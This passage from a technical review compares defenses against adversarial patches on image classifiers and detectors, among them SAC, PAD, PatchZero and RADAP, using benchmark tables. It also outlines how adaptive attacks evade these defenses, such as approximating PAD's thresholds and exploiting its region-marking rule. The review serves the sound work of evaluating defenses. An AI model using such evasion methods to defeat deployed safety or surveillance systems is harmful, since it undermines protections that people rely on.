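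Patch size could explain part of the conflict. Dutta and Zhang's patches covered 14% of the image, twice the area in Jujutsu's evasion test, and a larger patch can spread its effect over more pixels. Larger patches also make Jujutsu's repair harder. If Jujutsu's repair box is 102 pixels wide, it covers all of an 84 × 84 patch only when the most salient point is within 9 pixels of the patch's center in each direction. For a patch covering 7% of the image, the margin is about 21 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Jujutsu stopped almost all the 84 × 84 noise patches.

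The attacker's goal doesn't explain much of the difference in success either. IAP had to produce a chosen label, while the entropy-limited attack on Jedi was defined as changing the label to any other, yet the entropy-limited attack did far worse despite its easier goal. Against Jujutsu, both the evasion attack and IAP were targeted.

A weak original attack is a better explanation for Jedi than for Jujutsu. The patch that Tarchoun and colleagues restricted succeeded only 64% of the time before they restricted it. Their ordinary patch succeeded 49% of the time on ImageNet, and GNAP never exceeded 8% in their classification tests. Jujutsu's evasion attack started from patches that worked 99% of the time, so its weakness is more likely the shortened search.

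The difference that applies to both defenses is that Tarchoun and colleagues and *Jujutsu* tested universal patches, which had to work on many images, while IAP makes a new patch for one image at one position. A single image may need only a small change to be classified as the target, and the optimizer can build that change from texture already present. A universal patch must outweigh the content of any scene it is placed in, so it is more likely to be conspicuous. Universality also matters for Jujutsu's transplant test, since a faint change made for one image may have little effect in another. In Dutta and Zhang's Grad-CAM analysis on ResNet-50, the point of highest attention still lay inside the patch in almost half the images. If SmoothGrad would often have found it there too, the failure in those cases probably came from the transplant test and not from a lack of saliency.

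It may therefore still be hard to make a printed sticker that works in any scene without high entropy and high saliency. The available attacks don't settle this, because each changes several things at once. A more direct test would be to optimize universal and image-specific patches of the same size, toward the same target, under the same limit on entropy or saliency. If only the universal patches became less effective, the limited property would be necessary for a patch to be universal but not for it to fool the model.

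## How much protection survives across defenses

Developers of patch defenses usually write their own adaptive attacks, and these differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran adaptive attacks on nine uncertified defenses in their 2025 benchmark. Most did poorly. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected.

Both results need explaining, because SAC had kept almost all of its benefit in its developers' own adaptive test, and the attack on PAD did not use PAD's gradients.

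### How the benchmark attacked each defense

For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that the developers had published. They designed the other four themselves. Adyolo and NAPGuard are networks that an attacker can differentiate, so they added each network's output to the loss. In simplified form, the attack minimizes

L = person confidence + λ · patch confidence

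For local gradient smoothing, they penalized patches that weren't smooth. PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large general-purpose segmentation network. They judged that gradients could not be traced through SAM, so they instead required the patch to be consistent with its surroundings. They don't report the number of steps, the number of restarts or the value of λ for any of these attacks.

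The nine defenses therefore faced attacks of unequal strength. Five of the attacks, including the probably weak entropy search against Jedi, came from the defenses' own developers. Two defenses that are equally easy to evade can score differently if one faces an attack that uses its gradients and the other faces an attack that only loosely constrains the patch.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses are relatively robust if they use complex or random models, or if they test for a property that effective patches share. But complexity and randomness make gradients harder to use, so they can stop an attack even when many evading patches exist.

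### What an attacker gains just by choosing a patch

Zheng and colleagues plot and describe the adaptive results but don't list the scores. Their non-adaptive scores still set an upper limit on the AP a detector keeps when the attacker knows which defense is running. That attacker can try all eight attacks that the benchmark applied to every detector and keep the patch that leaves the lowest AP, without any new optimization.

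The table compares each defense's average AP over the eight attacks with its AP under the most effective one. The last two columns are calculated from the lowest score on each of the eleven detectors. Without a defense, the average AP was 30.74.

| Defense | Average attack | Most effective attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.88 | 41.53 | 19.35 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 40.76 | 15.47 |
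| Adyolo | 63.12 | 48.20 | 14.92 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 64.66 | 11.28 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 66.06 | 10.06 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 69.34 | 7.19 |

PAD loses 10 points to an attacker who never computes a gradient through it. SAC loses almost twice as much, which leaves it only 11 points above the undefended average. Part of each difference arises because some attacks are stronger even on an undefended detector. But an informed attacker can always reach the "most effective attack" score, so a higher score in an adaptive test on the same detectors and images would mean that the test had failed to find an attack that strong.

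### Why SAC held up in one test and failed in another

Zheng and colleagues used SAC's released weights and repeated Liu and colleagues' attack, but reached the opposite conclusion. The two studies used different patches, patch placements, and scoring methods.

Much of the gap existed before any attacker adapted. With Faster R-CNN as the detector and non-adaptive patches, SAC recovered 88% of the lost mAP in Liu and colleagues' COCO test with 100 × 100 patches, but 38% of the lost AP in the benchmark. An adaptive attacker in the benchmark therefore faced a localizer that was already missing most of what it should have found.

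The benchmark focuses on universal patches, while Liu and colleagues optimized one patch per image. In principle, this should have made the benchmark easier for SAC, but a universal patch may benefit from a better search. Its updates draw on many images, so errors in the estimated gradients can partly cancel out, whereas each of Liu and colleagues' patches received only 200 updates from one image. Neither study tested this explanation. Zheng and colleagues also don't state whether they kept a separate patch for each image when they repeated the attack.

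The scoring also differed. Liu and colleagues averaged over all COCO classes, while the benchmark counts only people. Jing's results make this an unlikely explanation. With Faster R-CNN on the pedestrian dataset INRIA-Person (clean mAP 96.13), SAC did extremely well against one kind of patch and badly against others. In the table, a patch counts as found if SAC's mask covers at least half of it.

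| Patch | Placement | Patches SAC found | mAP, no defense | mAP, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, 100 × 100 | One, in a corner | 100% | 3.84 | 96.16 |
| AdvPatch | On the pedestrians | 33.69% | 50.37 | 80.70 |
| GNAP | On the pedestrians | 0.67% | 72.23 | 72.41 |

SAC can evidently protect a person detector completely when the patch is a noise square in a corner. AdvPatch differs from that square in content, position, size and number, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

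The number of patches could matter because the benchmark attached one to every labelled person, and SAC's shape completion fails when several equal patches are far apart. However, SAC's gain hardly changed in the benchmark's test with up to three patches. The effect of position is less clear, and no published comparison isolates it. A patch on a person's chest hides part of the person even after SAC blacks it out, while a patch at a random position may cover nothing important.

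The best-supported explanation is that SAC was trained on PGD noise, which most of the benchmark's patches don't resemble. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's patches helped even against AdvTshirt, which was not in the training data. AP reached 64.47, compared with 45.06 after retraining on an older dataset of 25 patches. These patches were all non-adaptive, and Zheng and colleagues report no new adaptive attack on the retrained segmenter, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would survive one.

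### PAD and an attack that didn't use its gradients

PAD doesn't train on patches. It looks for regions that seem to come from a different source than the rest of the image, using two measurements. One is the mutual information between each small window and its neighbors:

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

H(A) and H(B) are the entropies of the two windows, and H(A, B) is the entropy of their paired pixels. I is high when knowing one window helps predict the other. For the other measurement, PAD recompresses the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and records how much each region changes. A region with a different compression history tends to change by a different amount.

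PAD averages the two maps, keeps roughly the highest 20% of values and removes isolated specks. It then uses SAM to divide the image into regions and blacks out any region with more than half its area marked.

Jing's main tests used patches from attacks that did not account for PAD, so the benchmark is the main evidence on adaptive attacks. The benchmark's substitute constraint has several weaknesses as a test.

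Matching a patch to its surroundings can make it much less harmful. If the context-matched patches were as weak as the benchmark's GNAP patches, AP would have stayed high even if PAD had missed them completely. The undefended AP under those patches would show whether they were that weak, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it in their account of the attack.

The constraint may also have targeted the wrong property. Jing argues that patches share little information with their surroundings, so mutual information should be low around a patch. But the printed formula assigns the most suspicion to windows where mutual information is high. This may work because mutual information is estimated from small windows. In two unrelated 8 × 8 windows of noise where all 64 values differ, each window has an entropy of 6 bits, and so do the 64 pairs of values. The estimate is therefore 6 + 6 − 6 = 6 bits,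 the maximum for windows of that size. Two windows of plain wall score 0. If PAD's code follows the printed formula, this part of PAD responds largely to busy texture, and an attacker should make the patch less busy instead of matching it to its context.

An attacker can also evade PAD without differentiating through SAM, because SAM only outlines regions and the averaged map determines which ones PAD erases. PAD therefore doesn't erase a patch that stays out of the map's top 20%, however SAM outlines it. The pixel counts and JPEG rounding used to compute the map have no useful gradients, but an attacker can replace both with smooth approximations when computing gradients, as other attacks do with thresholds.

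An attacker could also exploit PAD's rule about how much of a region must be marked before PAD erases it. Suppose a 4,000-pixel patch blends into a 10,000-pixel coat so well that SAM outlines only the coat. Even if PAD marks every pixel of the patch, only 40% of the region is marked, so PAD does not erase it. With a 6,000-pixel patch, PAD would erase the entire coat, which might hide the person as the attacker intended. This example is inferred from the published rule, not from an experiment.

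PAD is also hard to test because it is slow. It takes about 30 seconds per image, so one pass over 1,000 images takes more than eight hours, and 100 passes would take about 35 days. An attacker could save most of that time by using SAM only in the final checks. Until someone runs such an attack, PAD's robustness to informed attackers remains largely untested.

### Training PatchZero against adaptive patches

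PatchZero is a stronger test of whether a trained segmenter can resist an informed attacker, because Xu and colleagues differentiated through the full defense in both training and evaluation. After an initial stage with non-adaptive patches, they generated new adaptive patches at every training step, using the segmenter's current weights. As training went on, the patches became more colorful and granular for image classification and more structured for object detection.

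In image tests by Xu and colleagues, between 67% and 93% of PatchZero's gain survived adaptive attack. They also tested it on 202 video clips from UCF101, a dataset of human actions, with a patch covering 10% of each frame. PGD reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 3.96%. PatchZero raised it to 82.67% under adaptive attack, compared with 93.07% for a perfect mask, closing 88% of the gap between no defense and a perfect mask. The surviving share of PatchZero's gain on video can't be calculated without a non-adaptive score, and the attack ran for only 20 steps.

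The patches in the PASCAL VOC detection test appear to have been fragile. JPEG compression, a baseline that doesn't locate patches, raised AP from 6.5 to 30.0 against the non-adaptive ones. PatchZero scored 35.1 against adaptive patches. If ordinary compression can undo so much of an attack, a stronger attack probably exists, and PatchZero could score lower against it.

### How RADAP repairs a weak segmenter

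The segmenter in RADAP, a defense for face recognition, was trained only on non-adaptive patches and does badly against adaptive ones. RADAP adds a step called split and fill, which makes a partly successful evasion much less useful to the attacker.

Split and fill divides the segmenter's mask into an 8 × 8 grid. The face images are 112 × 112 pixels, so each cell has 14 × 14 = 196 pixels. If the segmenter marked more than 14 pixels in a cell, the defense masks the whole cell; otherwise it removes any mask from it. To keep a cell unmasked, an attacker must therefore hide about 93% of its pixels from the segmenter. Unlike SAC's shape completion, this step does not depend on assumptions about the shape or number of patches.

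The next table gives recognition accuracy in percent under non-adaptive and then adaptive attack, with the surviving gain in brackets. The R-mask is made of random rectangles, and the F-mask is made of random irregular blobs.

| Patch shape | RADAP's segmenter alone | With split and fill | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 91.39 → 16.45 (18%) | 84.72 → 82.85 (98%) | 30.76 → 14.42 (47%) |
| Sticker | 92.55 → 71.90 (78%) | 91.28 → 91.15 (100%) | 90.66 → 88.88 (98%) |
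| Respirator | 87.46 → 4.61 (5%) | 83.55 → 81.81 (98%) | 79.24 → 69.83 (88%) |
| R-mask | 92.11 → 61.38 (59%) | 89.97 → 89.76 (100%) | 88.98 → 85.37 (95%) |
| F-mask | 78.86 → 26.40 (28%) | 69.79 → 69.75 (100%) | 21.83 → 26.29 (128%) |

Undefended accuracy was close to zero for the first three shapes, 14% to 17% for the R-mask and about 6% for the F-mask.

When nobody attacks the segmenter, split and fill lowers accuracy on glasses patches from 91.39% to 84.72%, because masking whole cells hides more of the face. Under adaptive attack, it raises accuracy from 16.45% to 82.85%. Clean accuracy doesn't change, partly because the step also clears the mask from cells with only a few wrongly marked pixels.

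The surviving gains of almost 100% may be overstated. The attack replaced the segmenter's threshold with a sigmoid to obtain gradients, but split and fill adds another hard threshold, the count of 14 pixels. *RADAP* doesn't explain how gradients passed through it. If they didn't, the attack had little guidance on how to keep a cell uncovered. On the F-mask, accuracy differed by only 0.04 points between the two attacks, as one would expect if the adaptive attack had hardly adapted to the defense. An attack could target the pixel count more directly with a hinge penalty on the number of marked pixels in each cell.

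In the F-mask result, SAC scored higher against the adaptive attack than against the non-adaptive one. The adaptive attack's search therefore failed in at least one case, which makes the other scores less trustworthy.

These results also bear on the dispute over SAC. It kept almost all of its gain against stickers but less than half against glasses, whose thin frames don't resemble the squares SAC is designed to detect. SAC may withstand an adaptive attack only when the patch fits its assumptions.

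### NutNet and DIFFender

NutNet splits an image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learned only from clean images, it reconstructs patches poorly, and NutNet masks the blocks with a large error. An attacker can differentiate this error and add it to the loss:

L = person confidence + λ · mean over P of (x' − R(x'))²

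where R(x') is the reconstruction. Lowering the second term steers the patch toward patterns that the autoencoder reproduces well. NutNet had the highest average AP in the benchmark's non-adaptive test, but Zheng and colleagues found it more susceptible to adaptive attack than DIFFender. According to their summary, NutNet's developers had argued that a separate model for finding patches may itself be open to attack. The same applies to an autoencoder.

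DIFFender finds and repairs patches with a diffusion model, which adds fresh random noise on every run. A change that helps the patch under one draw of noise may not help under the next, and Zheng and colleagues think this is why the adaptive attack did less damage. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over several draws. If the draws are independent, averaging 16 of them cuts the random error to a quarter but takes 16 times as much computation. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete, and their version gave less protection than most of the other defenses to begin with.

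### When the defender retrains and the attacker optimizes again

A defender can add evading patches to the training set, but an attacker can then optimize new patches against the retrained network. Adyolo, which adds a "patch" class to the object detector YOLOv2, simulates this process during training by alternating between optimizing the patches and updating the detector.

This wasn't enough to protect Adyolo in the benchmark, where it lost ground under a new adaptive attack by Zheng and colleagues. Among the defenses that segment or detect patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected by adaptive attack. Adyolo also generalized poorly to unfamiliar patches. Its AP was 18.29 against non-adaptive AdvCloak patches and rose only to 22.36 after retraining on the benchmark's larger dataset, which didn't include AdvCloak patches.

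In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied several rounds of attack and defense on the detector YOLOv10. They used no localizer, so their results apply to removal defenses only by analogy. They optimized a patch against an ordinary detector, trained the detector to find people despite that patch, and then optimized a new patch against the hardened detector. They repeated this process up to a fifth hardened detector.

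Across experiments, each round added either one patch or three, and the detector trained either on only the latest patches or on all the earlier ones too. Every test used four newly optimized patches that the detector had not seen in training. Replacing the patches with plain gray squares lowered AP from 0.59 to 0.52 just by covering part of each person, so any drop below 0.52 came from the pattern on the patch.

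When each training round used one new patch and no earlier ones, the patches lowered AP by another 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. With three new patches per round, a detector resisted the latest patches better but those from the previous round worse. Training on all the earlier patches fixed this. Hardened detectors generally did better than the original, but new patches still lowered their AP more than gray squares did. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough, though they caution that other training settings could change the results.

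A localizer might do better in such a contest because it only has to mark the patch, while a hardened detector must recognize the person around it. It could still lose the ability to detect earlier patches, so a defender should keep them in the training set. The attacker also needs less compute. Bayer and colleagues optimized one patch in about 3.5 hours on a consumer graphics card, while hardening the detector took 100 passes over COCO's training images.

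Xu and colleagues were more optimistic about PatchZero, but the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Xu's team trained PatchZero's segmenter on new patches at every step, not just a few per round, and evaluated it with the same kind of attack they had used in training. A more demanding test would freeze the final segmenter and attack it with a different loss or optimizer.

Defenses that never train on patches do not need to be retrained. PAD is one example. Wang, Ni and colleagues propose another in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, partly because existing defenses tend to depend on prior knowledge or extensive training data. But an attacker can also optimize against a fixed rule. *DiffPAD* (2025) says that defenses that use image processing to look for signs of tampering are unsuccessful against adaptive attacks that avoid misleading gradients.

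### Comparing surviving gains

The table below lists results with all three scores available. Scores are comparable only within a row, because tasks and measures differ between rows. The surviving gains are easier to compare across rows, but they still depend on how strong each study's attack was.

| Defense and test | No defense | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
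| RADAP with split and fill, glasses | 0.00 | 84.72 | 82.85 | 98% |
| SAC, COCO, 100 × 100 patches | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 97% |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 93% |
| PatchZero, PASCAL VOC, PGD | 6.5 | 41.5 | 35.1 | 82% |
| Distribution clamping, CARLA | 19.33 | 44.33 | 38.00 | 75% |
| PatchZero, ImageNet, PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 67% |
| SAC, faces, glasses | 0.00 | 30.76 | 14.42 | 47% |
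| RADAP's segmenter alone, glasses | 0.00 | 91.39 | 16.45 | 18% |
| Local gradient smoothing, COCO, 100 × 100 patches | 14.4 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 7% |

The low values are more reliable than the high ones, which may only reflect a poor search for an effective patch. SAC has values near both the top and the middle of the range, so a single figure for a defense means little unless the patch and the task are stated.

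A high value is more credible if it stays high under a longer attack. RADAP's attack and PatchZero's image attacks took 100 steps, and SAC's took 200. An evaluator could report the score after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. If the score is still falling at 1,000 steps, the defense's true score is lower than the one in the table.

Restarts help because a single run can get stuck. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a patch that evades the localizer for an image, five independent runs have an 83% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator should keep the most harmful patch for each image, since averaging over runs would hide the successes. For universal patches, the evaluator should optimize several and report the most harmful one.

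An attack with a separate localizer loss also needs a sweep of λ over several orders of magnitude, including λ = 0, which reproduces the non-adaptive attack. Such a sweep would have prevented a result like SAC's 128%, because its best attack is at least as strong as the non-adaptive one.

Finally, the evaluator should run the evading patches on the undefended model, because they may be weaker attacks, and none of the surviving gains in the table accounts for that. For patches that cover part of an object, a plain gray square of the same size is a useful control, because a defense that erases the patch can't be expected to recover the part of the object underneath.
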